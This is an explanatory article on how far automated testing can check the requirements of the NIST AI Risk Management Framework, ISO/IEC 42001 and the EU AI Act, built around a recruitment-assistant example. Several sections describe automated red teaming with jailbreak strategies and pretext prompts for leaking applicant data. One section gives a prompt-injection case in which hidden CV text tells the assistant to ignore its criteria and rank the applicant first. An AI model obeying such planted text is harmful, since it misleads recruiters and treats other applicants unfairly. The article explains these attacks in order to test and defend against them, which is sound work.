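# AI risk framework requirements that no automated test covers

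## What AI risk frameworks require and what automated testing does

An AI risk framework sets out what an organisation should do, and what its AI systems should be like, to reduce the harm those systems cause. Three frameworks come up in most discussions of compliance. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance, ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that organisations can be certified against, and the European Union's AI Act is law.

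All three consist of requirements, which are things an organisation or an AI system has to do or be, whether they are required by law, needed for certification or only recommended. To meet a requirement, an organisation puts controls in place, such as a policy, a review step or a limit on who has access.

Automated tests can check some requirements. Software runs and scores such a test without a person judging the result, and the result would change if the organisation or the system breached the requirement. A familiar example for language models is automated red teaming, in which software sends hostile or tricky inputs to an AI system and scores the responses. Sending prompts to a model does not show whether an organisation meets requirements about people, records and decisions, such as who is responsible for the system, where its training data came from, and whether anyone should use it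 for a given purpose at all.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST is a US government agency that works on measurement and technical standards. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed it to work on AI risk, and after three workshops and public comment on two drafts, it published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework is voluntary and is intended for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems.

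The core of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework has four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture. Map establishes what a system is for, who will use it and whom it may affect. Measure covers analysing and testing the risks identified through Map, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them and in what order. Govern applies at every stage of an organisation's risk management, while the other three apply to particular systems at particular points in their lifecycles.

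Each function is divided into categories and then into numbered subcategories, which are the actual requirements. Under Measure 2.7, for instance, the organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system. There is no pass mark. The organisation chooses the method, decides how much resilience is enough and records what it found, so even a requirement that sounds technical is partly about the organisation's conduct.

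NIST does not certify or inspect organisations for compliance with the framework. An organisation compares its own practice with the subcategories, perhaps using a companion playbook, and tells customers or regulators the result. A customer can make the framework binding by writing it into a contract.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. In August 2026, NIST still had the 2023 text on its site, with a notice that a revised version was in progress.

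### ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. It focuses on the organisation more than on any AI system, and its main clauses cover leadership, planning, risk assessment, internal audit and correcting failures.

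Annex A adds a catalogue of 38 controls under nine headings, including AI policies, internal organisation, data, the system life cycle, and relations with suppliers and customers. An organisation compares the catalogue with its own risks and writes a "statement of applicability", which gives a reason for each control it includes or leaves out.

No law requires a company to follow the standard, though a large customer may require it. A company shows that it conforms by passing an audit from an outside certification body. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Certification covers the management system and does not establish how a given model behaves when someone attacks it.

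ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not establish compliance with European law, although vendors' marketing can suggest that it does. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard sets process-oriented management requirements but no verification procedures specific to the Act.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places few or no duties on most systems. The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I) or systems with a use listed in Annex III. Examples in the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, include robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, credit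 scoring and software that sorts CVs for recruiters.

Articles 8 to 17 contain the core duties for these systems, and they bind the provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must:

- run a risk management system (Article 9) and govern its training and test data (Article 10);
- write technical documentation (Article 11) and build in automatic logging (Article 12);
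- give deployers, the organisations that use the system, adequate instructions (Article 13);
- design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14);
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15);
- keep a quality management system that holds all of this together (Article 17).

Articles 8 and 16 tie the list together and add some formal obligations. Deployers have separate duties further on in the Act.

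Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show that it conforms to the Act. Buscemi and colleagues describe two procedures for this. Either the provider assesses the system itself, which is called internal control, or the assessment is done by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state. Both procedures require evidence covering everything from design to monitoring after the sale. Most Annex III uses, including recruitment, go through internal control, so much of the Act depends on companies judging their own evidence honestly, though market surveillance authorities can check it afterwards.

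Many guides still give 2 August 2026, the AI Act's original general date of application, as the deadline for high-risk systems, but the EU postponed that deadline in July 2026. It did so through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the regulation's recitals, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. High-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Articles 8 to 17 are all in those sections.

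General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, come under a separate chapter that has applied since August 2025. Their providers must document the models, pass information to companies that build on them, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also run evaluations that include adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

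A voluntary code of practice spells out these duties, and the Commission presents it as a practical tool for compliance. Following the code does not give a provider the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a European standard. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

### The European standards behind the Act

Phrases like "an appropriate level of robustness" give an engineer little guidance. The EU usually addresses this through harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and whose references the Commission then publishes in the EU's Official Journal. A company that conforms to one has a presumption of conformity with the part of the law that the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as shifting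 the burden of proof to the authorities, who would then have to show that the system does not comply.

The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then a second one in August 2025.

One standard, which covers the quality management system of Article 17, is now finished. It has been called EN 18286:2026 since July 2026, and older texts use its draft name, prEN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation. According to Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal.

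The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is at an earlier stage. According to its title page, the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national members for enquiry in May 2026. Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July, along with drafts on logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and dataset quality. In October the European Parliament said that EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard published and that the rest were unfinished.

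The first part of the Act to gain a usable standard is therefore an organisational one. The draft standard on cybersecurity, where attack-style testing would probably matter most, is not yet available, so a vendor that sells a test "for Article 15" is currently relying on its own interpretation of the law.

### How an automated red-teaming run works

For example, a company might sell a recruitment assistant that reads CVs, ranks applicants and answers recruiters' questions about them. The company would want to know whether the assistant will give one applicant's personal details to someone who has no right to them.

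An engineer begins by choosing what to test. Promptfoo, a widely used testing tool, divides this choice into "plugins" and "strategies". Plugins cover types of failure, such as leaking personal data, taking actions beyond the system's authority, and passing along malicious database commands. Strategies are ways of presenting the attack, such as a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to bypass a model's restrictions. The engineer also gives the tool a short description of the assistant, including who uses it and what it must not do.

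A generator, usually a language model, then writes the prompts. For the data-leak plugin it might produce fifty. Some are direct requests for an applicant's home address. Others use a pretext, such as a recruiter who has lost a file and needs the applicant's phone number before an interview in ten minutes. The chosen strategy then modifies these prompts. In more elaborate versions, an attacking model revises the prompt after each refusal and tries again.

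The tool sends every prompt to the target and records each answer. The target is the assistant as the company has configured it, with its instructions, filters and database access. The configuration matters because the same model can be safe in one setup and leak data in another.

A grader then checks the answer. The grader is commonly another language model, which receives the prompt, the answer and a written rule, for example that the answer must not disclose contact details of an applicant whom the user has no permission to see. It returns pass or fail, often with a sentence of explanation. Some failures can be detected without a model. If the test database contains an invented phone number, a plain text search will show whether the answer contains it.

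If three of the fifty answers fail, the tool reports an attack success rate of 3/50, or 6%. If none fail in fifty independent tries, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. That limit applies only to the kinds of prompts this generator writes, and a determined person may write other kinds. The grader also makes mistakes in both directions, and the company may change the model or its instructions the following week. The run provides useful evidence about one version of one system under one set of attacks, and it is easy to repeat.

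The last step is to attach framework labels. Promptfoo's documentation page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* assigns five privacy plugins to Measure 2.10, the NIST subcategory on examining and documenting privacy risk. The report therefore lists the three leaks as findings under Measure 2.10. The tool's makers assigned these labels beforehand, and the run does not check whether the probe tests what the subcategory covers. Here the two match fairly well, although the company still has to document the risk.

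Buscemi and colleagues match the Act's requirements to ways of verifying them. Red teaming is only one of the seven methods they list for Article 15, which also include stress testing and checks for data drift. They list no empirical test for human oversight under Article 14.

### A prompt injection and a name

Two requirements on the same recruitment assistant show how far apart these things can lie.

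Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, a job applicant might add white text to the white background of a CV, telling the assistant to ignore its criteria and rank this candidate first. Testing software submits two copies of a mediocre CV, one with the hidden line and one without, and compares their rankings. If the hidden line moves the CV from fortieth place to first, and does so again when the test is repeated, the assistant is vulnerable. Engineers then add a filter and the software runs the test again. The test requires no human judgment, and its result tracks resistance to manipulation, which Article 15 is concerned with.

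Article 17 requires the provider of the same assistant to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar control, A.3.2, on roles and responsibilities. Measure 8.1 of the code of practice for general-purpose models is more detailed and has providers allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. What that allocation involves is open to argument. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis of the commitment that contains this measure, and it concentrates on 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. It examines the rule's wording, the surrounding law and the rule's purpose before giving a checklist.

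Prompting the assistant cannot test whether this duty is met. An engineer can ask the assistant who is responsible for it, and the assistant will give a name if its instructions contain one. The answer will be the same whether or not that person knows about the role, has the authority to take the assistant out of service, or still works at the company.

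## How to decide whether a requirement has an automated test

Software can test whether the recruitment assistant resists a hidden instruction, but it cannot test whether the person named as responsible really has that responsibility. Most requirements are harder to place than these two. Four questions help:

1. What is the requirement about: the system's output, a setting or record, the data, the organisation, or people in a particular setting?
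2. Can software get the evidence by querying the system or the infrastructure around it?
3. Who sets the pass mark?
4. Would the result change if the organisation breached the requirement?

A requirement's subject matter is determined by its wording, not by the heading above it. The Measure function in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) includes documentation (Measure 2.1) and the choice of people who take part in assessments (Measure 1.3), although its name suggests a list of tests. One requirement can also combine different kinds of duties. Under Govern 2.1, an organisation documents its roles and responsibilities and also makes them clear to individuals and teams. Checking what a document contains takes different evidence from checking what staff understand, so the questions need to be answered separately for each duty.

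Software can send prompts to an AI system and read the settings, logs and cloud accounts around it. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that reads settings and metadata with temporary, read-only credentials, for example to find staff accounts without two-step login. Neither prompts nor settings show what people agreed in a meeting or whether a manager read a report before signing it.

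The law sets a few pass marks. Article 19 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months, so a program can check the retention period against that minimum. Usually the organisation sets the pass mark. NIST's *Measure*, a page of the framework's playbook, advises organisations to define acceptable limits for system performance. NIST took a similar approach in a draft evaluation framework of August 2026, which gives organisations a structured way to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

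Suppose the recruitment assistant leaks personal data in 6% of attacks. It passes if the company has set its limit at 10% and fails if the limit is 5%. A pass is still useful information, but it only shows that the company met its own limit, and someone has to judge whether that limit is strict enough.

### Why a breach has to change the result

The question about breaches determines whether a requirement has an automated test, and the other three mostly help to answer it. For example, two companies might sell identical recruitment assistants. One has a policy on who may stop the assistant, and a manager who knows the policy and has used it. The other has no such policy. If a test gives both companies the same score, it does not test for the policy, even if the vendor labels it as a policy test.

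Probability gives a more exact version of this. The odds that a company meets a requirement, after it passes a test, are:

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass | requirement met) ÷ P(pass | requirement breached)

Suppose a company is as likely to meet a requirement as to breach it. If 90% of companies that meet the requirement pass the test, and 30% of those in breach also pass, then a company that passes has a 75% chance of meeting the requirement. If 90% of both groups pass, the chance stays at 50%, so the test adds no information. These rates are usually unknown, but imagining how a company that meets the requirement and one that breaches it would each do on the test gives a rough idea of them.

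A test's result can also change for reasons unrelated to the requirement. Bandara and colleagues tried their platform on one workspace, for a finance company they call representative. A probe read 2,847 log entries and found unredacted personal data, including 43 email addresses and 112 patterns that looked like full names. The platform recorded this as a critical failure under Article 14 of the AI Act, which is about human oversight.

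The leak is a real privacy problem, but the probe tests how the company handles its logs. The company could clean them up and pass without anyone overseeing the AI system, and a company with an excellent overseer would fail if its logs were untidy.

### Four outcomes

The questions lead to one of four outcomes for each duty:

- Tested: software measures the thing the requirement is about, and a breach changes the result.
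- Tested by proxy: software measures something related. A breach often changes the result, but an organisation could breach the requirement and pass, or meet it and fail.
- Record check only: software confirms that a document, log or setting exists and has the right form. A missing record fails, while a false or useless one can pass.
- No test: no result that software now produces depends on whether the organisation meets the requirement.

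"Tested" does not mean proved, since any set of attack prompts is only a sample.

A complete set of records is reassuring, which makes it easy to overlook whether the records reflect what happens in practice. For example, a program that checks for a name in the recruitment assistant's "owner" field would accept the name of someone who has never heard of the assistant.

Software can do better where it can compare a record with the thing the record describes. Bandara and colleagues' platform compared the finance company's register of AI systems with its cloud account. The account had four active models, and one of them, a custom classifier in live use, was missing from the register. Reading the register alone would not have revealed the omission. Software can't check a manager's authority to overrule the sales team this way, because that authority, unlike a model, leaves no trace in a cloud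 account.

### Six requirements worked through

The table applies the questions to six requirements and splits two of them into separate duties.

| Duty | What it is about | Can software reach the evidence? | Who sets the pass mark? | Could a breach still pass? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1): tell people they are dealing with an AI | System output | Yes | The law | Rarely | Tested |
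| AI Act, Article 14: let the overseer stop or override the system | System output | Yes | The law, in general terms | Rarely | Tested |
| AI Act, Article 14: enable people to oversee it effectively | People in a setting | Very little | The provider, for now | Yes | No test |
| NIST Measure 2.7: evaluate and document security and resilience | The organisation and system output | Partly | The organisation | Yes | Tested by proxy |
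| NIST Measure 2.1: document test sets, metrics and tools | A record | Mostly | The organisation | Yes, with an incomplete record | Record check only |
| NIST Govern 2.1: document roles and lines of communication | A record | Yes | The organisation | Yes, with a false record | Record check only |
| NIST Govern 2.1: make those roles clear to staff | People in a setting | No | The organisation | Yes | No test |
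| ISO/IEC 42001, A.7.5: record where data came from | The data and the organisation | Partly | The organisation | Yes, with a false record | Record check only |

Article 50(1) is the easiest case. Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people to inform them that it is an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably attentive person. An automated test can open a chat with the recruitment assistant on every channel the company offers, as an applicant would, and check for the notice. If an engineer deletes the notice, the next run fails. A person still has to judge whether the exception for obvious cases applies, and whether applicants will see the notice if it is in pale grey type.

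A program can test the stop function in Article 14 by sending the stop command halfway through a ranking and confirming that the ranking stops. But under the article, overseers should also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and stay aware that people tend to trust a machine too much. Even if the stop command works, a recruiter with forty rankings to approve before lunch may never use it.

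Automated red teaming tests Measure 2.7 only by proxy, because it measures how well a model resists attack, while the subcategory is about whether the organisation evaluates and documents security and resilience. A company that licenses a robust model and never evaluates it could score better under an outsider's attack than a company that evaluates its assistant thoroughly and documents a poor result, even though only the second company does what Measure 2.7 describes.

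The same attack run counts as a test under Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers how robust the system actually is. Whether a run counts therefore depends on both the run and the requirement. A vendor cannot reuse the result for another framework just because both frameworks have a heading about security.

For Measure 2.1, testing software can produce much of the record as it runs, including the test set, the metric and the version of the tool. That part is fairly trustworthy because nobody had to remember to write it. But the company may also have asked ten recruiters to try the assistant for a week. If nobody wrote up that trial, the automatic record will look complete even though it leaves the trial out.

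For Govern 2.1, software can compare the names on a responsibility chart with the staff directory and flag anyone who has left. It cannot determine from the chart whether anyone has read it, so an auditor would ask a sample of staff. NIST recommends "accountability metrics" for finding out whether lines of responsibility are clear, but the recommendation does not include any.

Under control A.7.5, an organisation defines and documents a process for recording the provenance of its data, meaning where the data came from and what has happened to it since. A program can confirm that every dataset has a provenance entry, and can use a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes, to confirm that the entry matches the file. But if a supplier wrongly described a set of old CVs as licensed for training, both checks would still pass.

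### No test yet, and no test possible

Some duties with the outcome "no test" could be tested, but nobody has built a suitable test. A test is possible when people can say in advance what a breach would look like and software could observe it.

Software could partly test whether oversight is effective by slipping a few deliberately wrong rankings into a recruiter's queue and counting how many the recruiter catches. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners spot them. The recruiter's catch rate would depend on what they do, but it would only be a proxy for effective oversight, since they might catch planted errors and miss subtler ones. For Govern 2.1, a program could ask staff whom they would tell about a data leak and compare their answers with the responsibility chart.

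Other duties involve making a judgment or accepting responsibility for one, and no test could determine whether an organisation has done that well. For example, after completing NIST's Map function, organisations should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" about an AI system. Software can confirm that someone recorded a decision, but to check whether it was right, the software would need the correct answer in advance, and working out that answer is the organisation's job.

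Under Govern 2.3, an organisation's executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk, such as whether to use AI to rank job applicants. A language model might give a good opinion on this, but the executives would still have to take responsibility for the decision.

Sometimes a requirement can't be tested automatically because the evidence has been lost. If a supplier copied CVs from the internet years ago and kept no notes, better software won't show what the applicants had agreed to.

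An organisation should record whether a requirement has no automated test because the tool is missing or because the requirement needs a person's judgment, since a missing tool may appear next year. Under Measure 1.1 of NIST's framework, organisations document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, and the playbook adds that they should give their reasons.

### Language models that read the paperwork

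A language model can now read a company's policies and list what is missing, so these distinctions may seem out of date. Marino and Lane (2026) go further in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, arguing that compliance will have to become automatic. Manual compliance is expensive, and they cite an estimate that the AI Act alone could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. It is also slow, so the system has probably changed by the time human assessors finish.

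Researchers have built tools of this kind, and they work fairly well. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, January 2026) presents one. The user spends about half an hour filling in a 23-section model card, a structured description of the AI system that covers matters such as intended use, data collection and human oversight. A language model compares the relevant sections with each article of the chosen laws and gives each pair a violation score, from 0 for full compliance to 5 for a critical violation. Checking a system against five policies, including the AI Act, takes under two minutes and costs about $3.

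To measure PASTA's accuracy, Yang and colleagues had three lawyers score 324 pairs of card sections and legal articles. PASTA's violation scores had a rank correlation of 0.626 with the lawyers' median scores, where 1 means both ranked the pairs in the same order. The correlation for relevance, or how much a section matters to an article, was 0.761. PASTA came within one point of the lawyers' violation score in 94% of pairs, but that figure somewhat overstates its accuracy because it did best on the common, mild cases and tended to underrate severe ones. The lawyers did not agree especially closely with one another either, at 0.594 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

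Of the twelve practitioners who tried PASTA, seven thought they knew the rules, but the tool pointed out major obligations that five of those seven had overlooked. However, PASTA and the lawyers read the same descriptions, and the study did not check those descriptions against the systems, so it measured agreement about text. One participant said they might delete whatever PASTA flagged from their documentation, which could improve their score without changing their system.

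*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses questionnaires instead. Its system reads a company's answers about accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight, and sorts any shortcomings into 20 types. It uses keyword rules for clear answers and a language model for ambiguous ones, then ranks possible fixes.

Driouich and colleagues tested the system on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. It scored 0.831 on F1, a measure that combines the share of gaps found with the share of findings that are right. The underlying figures imply that it found 32 of the 37 gaps and raised eight false alarms. The best alternative, a general language model with a few examples in its prompt, scored 0.533. The result is good, but the sample is small and the researchers did not formally measure how well the two experts agreed.

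ComplianceAtlas got a perfect score on log retention, but it only compares the period a company states with the six-month legal minimum and does not look at the logs. A company could state twelve months while its storage deletes everything after thirty days, and the answer would pass. The keyword rules are similarly weak, because wording that signals compliance suppresses a gap unless the supporting note contains a word such as "partially" or "roadmap". A company that falsely writes "yes" can therefore avoid a flag that an honest company gets for writing "partially". Driouich and colleagues warn of false assurance and want qualified professionals to review the output.

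Both tools examine only documents. They improve on older record checks, which could confirm that a policy existed but not whether it made sense, because a language model can judge whether the text would satisfy the requirement if the text were true. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4. A newer model would probably match the lawyers more closely, but it still could not tell from a model card whether the card is accurate.

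### Evidence that software collects during training

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, April 2026) adapts the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) for AI. OSCAL is a NIST format for writing security controls and assessment results as structured files that software can read. The US government's FedRAMP programme uses it when authorising cloud services. The paper adds 16 properties for AI, such as the metric, the threshold, the reason for the threshold and the related risk.

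A compliance officer writes the checks in an OSCAL file, and a developer adds a few lines to the training code. While the model trains, the software runs the checks, computes checksums of the data and lists the software components in use. It saves the results in OSCAL format, with an open item for each failed check.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried this on a credit-scoring model with a public dataset of 1,000 German credit records. One check compared how often different age groups had a favourable outcome in the data. The ratio was 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50, so the check failed, and in its strictest mode the software would have halted training. This scheme examines practice because it measures the actual data and the model's outputs, so its results depend on both.

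Whoever writes the file still sets the pass marks. The minimum for gender was 0.80, taken from a US guideline on employment discrimination, while the minimum for age was 0.50. With a minimum of 0.25, the same data would have passed. The format has a field for justifying each minimum, but a person has to decide whether the justification is sound. Someone should also read the results, because Cilla Ugarte and colleagues give the gender ratio as 0.818 in their table, which passes, and as 0.787 in their text, which would fail.

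The scheme leaves out the organisational duties in Articles 16 and 17 of the AI Act. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe it as covering Articles 9 to 15, but they link its evidence-gathering probes only to Articles 9 to 12 and Article 15. No probe covers human oversight. The first author, Rodrigo Cilla Ugarte, founded the company that develops the software, as the paper discloses.

An organisation could combine the two approaches and give a language model access to logs, settings, staff directories and email as well as policies. That would probably turn some cases of "no test yet" into tests or useful proxies. Marino and Lane say such a system would need complete, current information, and someone would have to be able to verify whatever comes from outside parties. They describe this verification as an open problem, particularly where a supplier will not give direct access to its data. If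 facts are missing, the system may declare a company compliant when it is not, which they regard as worse than wrongly declaring it non-compliant.

The design has an "Inspector" that looks for violations and a "Mechanic" that repairs them, and they alternate until the Inspector finds none. The Mechanic can edit code, data, models and documentation. If the Inspector reads only documentation, the cycle can end with a flawless policy but no change in what anyone does. PASTA's user could have got a similar result by deleting the flagged text. Giving the Inspector logs and settings that the Mechanic cannot rewrite would prevent this for technical requirements, but somebody would still have to ask the staff about Govern 2.1.

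## What the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 ask that no test covers

The core of NIST's framework has 72 subcategories: 19 under Govern, 18 under Map, 22 under Measure and 13 under Manage. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls. Neither document sorts its requirements by whether software can test them, so a reader has to judge each one by what a program could observe.

When a subcategory combines several duties, the table classifies it by the duty that can be checked most fully. Govern 2.1, for example, goes under "record check only" because organisations document their roles, although no test shows whether staff understand them. This rule favours testing tools, so the real gap is probably larger than the table shows. A subcategory goes under "no test" if it concerns what people do, decide or understand and its wording doesn't call for a record.

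| Function | Tested | Tested by proxy | Record check only | No test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 0 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 19 |
| Map | 0 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 18 |
| Measure | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 22 |
| Manage | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| All | 5 | 14 | 44 | 9 | 72 |

Record checks do not count as tests here, so 53 of the NIST framework's 72 subcategories (74%) have no automated test. Automated red teaming can test only a few of the other 19, mainly Measure 2.6, 2.7, 2.10 and 2.11, which cover safety, security, privacy and bias. The rest need different software, such as a monitoring system or a program that reads cloud accounts. If every duty in a subcategory had to be testable, only Measure 2.4 and Manage 3.2, which are both about monitoring, would count as tested.

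These figures are not a compliance score, because NIST does not intend its core as a checklist and organisations may choose which subcategories to apply. The count also gives executive responsibility the same weight as a list of test sets.

### Govern

Most of Govern is about policies and procedures. Software can find them but cannot observe whether people follow them. Govern 2.2, for example, calls for training that enables staff and partners to carry out their duties. A program can confirm that a recruiter finished a course and scored 80% on the quiz, but this doesn't show whether the recruiter would now question a strange ranking from the assistant.

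Govern 6.1 covers policies on risks from third parties, including infringement of someone else's intellectual property. A company might have a standard clause that makes suppliers liable for copyright claims. Software can check every contract for that clause, but finding it doesn't establish whether a small supplier could pay such a claim.

Govern 4.1 calls for policies and practices that foster a "critical thinking and safety-first mindset". The subcategory counts as a record check because the policy is a document, but its purpose is to foster the mindset. Software could send out a staff survey and add up the answers, but the employees whose answers matter most, those who are afraid of their manager, may not answer honestly.

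No test covers two subcategories, Govern 2.3 and Govern 3.1. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. Govern 3.1 calls for a team with varied backgrounds, disciplines and experience to inform those decisions. Personnel software can count the disciplines in a team, but it cannot show whether the team's only lawyer influenced a decision. NIST may change Govern 3.1 in its revision of the framework, given the White House's instruction on diversity, equity and inclusion.

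Software can check more of Govern 1.6, on keeping an inventory of AI systems, than of the other requirements, because it can compare the inventory with a cloud account. For Govern 6.2, on contingency plans for failures at a supplier, an engineer can use a program to cut off the supplier's model in a test environment and see whether the fallback takes over. Both checks are proxies for the requirements. For example, the inventory may match the cloud account but omit a chatbot that the sales team pays for with a credit card.

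### Map

Software cannot directly test any part of the NIST framework's Map function, in which an organisation works out what its system is for and whom it could harm. Nearly every subcategory of Map results in a document.

Under Map 1.1, the organisation understands and documents the system's intended purposes, its users and the settings in which they will use it. Suppose the recruitment company writes that its assistant ranks applicants for office jobs, and a hospital then uses it to rank nurses. The document is still complete and in the right form, but it doesn't cover the hospital's use.

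Map 1.5 is about risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to accept. A program can find the limit in a policy, but people have to judge whether that limit is strict enough.

A Map document written in good faith can also be wrong. NIST notes that the people in charge of one stage of an AI system's lifecycle often cannot see or control the others. For example, the engineers who describe the assistant's users may never have met a recruiter.

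Map 1.6 is the only subcategory with no test. It calls for the relevant people to contribute to the system's requirements and understand them. NIST gives the example "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". An engineer might take this to mean encrypting the database and a recruiter might take it to mean hiding applicants' ages, so both could approve the requirement without noticing that they disagree.

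### Measure

Half of the 22 subcategories in Measure have a test or a proxy. For Measure 2.4, on monitoring the system in use, software can plant a fault and check whether an alert goes off. For Measure 2.5, on validity and reliability, it can check reliability by submitting the same CV twice and comparing the scores. Validity is harder to test, because a valid ranking would put the people who would do the job best at the top, and the company has no data on how the applicants it rejected would have done.

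Measure 2.6 requires the organisation to show that the system can fail safely. A program can feed the assistant a corrupted file and check that it stops instead of producing a ranking. Measure 2.6 also requires the remaining risk to stay within the organisation's tolerance, which the organisation sets under Map 1.5.

Eight of the subcategories under Measure 2 refer back to what the organisation identified in Map. A privacy test for Measure 2.10, for instance, covers the privacy risks the organisation identified there. If nobody noticed that recruiters in one branch can see applicants from another, the company will not ask for a test of it, and the results will not show the problem.

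Other subcategories depend on consultation. Under Measure 4.1, the organisation connects its measurements to the setting where people use the system, and consults domain experts and other users about them. Under Measure 4.3, it identifies improvements and declines partly by consulting affected communities. Software can find the minutes of a meeting with rejected applicants, but it can't establish whether the company changed anything because of what they said unless someone recorded the reason for the change.

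### Measure 1.1 and the risks that nobody measures

NIST expects some risks to go untested. Under Measure 1.1, the organisation chooses ways to measure the risks it found in the Map function, starting with the most significant, and documents the risks and characteristics it will not or cannot measure.

Risks that a company will not measure and risks that it cannot measure lead to different entries. The recruitment company might decide not to measure how the assistant treats applicants over 60 because it has too few of them and a proper study would cost too much this year. A larger budget could remove that entry. The company might also be unable to measure how many good candidates never apply because they dislike being screened by software. Those people leave no CV, so this entry needs some other kind of inquiry.

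A program can check that the list of unmeasured risks exists, but an empty list in the right format would also pass. An empty list should worry a reader more than a long one, because it means the company believes it can measure every risk. A testing tool cannot write the list by itself, since it only has results for what it tested. The company could make a first draft by taking the risks identified under Map and crossing off those that its tests address.

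A company that starts with the risks its tool happens to test meets the first duty only if those are also its largest risks. Leaks and prompt injection may well be the largest risks for a customer-service chatbot, but for a system that ranks job applicants, unfair rejection is probably more serious, and it is harder to test.

Under Measure 3.2, the organisation considers ways to track the remaining risks where current measurement techniques are inadequate or no metric exists. The recruitment company could interview career advisers twice a year about whether people avoid its clients' vacancies, which would provide weak but useful evidence.

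### Measure 1.3 and independent assessors

Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. The organisation also consults domain experts, users, outsiders and affected communities where its risk tolerance makes this necessary.

The standard of independence is fairly low, since a colleague from another team is enough and the wording doesn't require an outside auditor. Software could catch engineers reviewing their own work by comparing the assessor's name with the list of people who wrote the code, but it would miss a reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date. This partial check would be easy to automate, but the tool for it is missing.

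An automated test is somewhat independent of the developers, because its grader is fixed and they cannot argue for a pass. But the developers often choose which attacks to run, describe the system to the tool and set the limit for passing. If they do all three, the test is repeatable but not independent.

NIST has also published a crosswalk, a table that matches its subcategories with items in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It matches Measure 1.3 with several items on risk and impact assessment and with the standard's internal audit programme. The audit rule is stronger because an organisation must choose auditors in a way that ensures objectivity and impartiality.

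### Manage

Under Manage 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether its development or deployment should proceed. A company can set up its release software so that nothing goes live until a manager clicks "approve". An automated test could then check for a record of the approval, but that record would not show that the manager felt free to refuse.

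Under Manage 2.1, the organisation considers the resources it needs to manage the risks, and workable non-AI alternatives. The recruitment company's customers might do just as well with a structured application form and two trained readers. No attack on the assistant will show whether they need it. Manage 1.2, on deciding which risks to treat first, also has no test.

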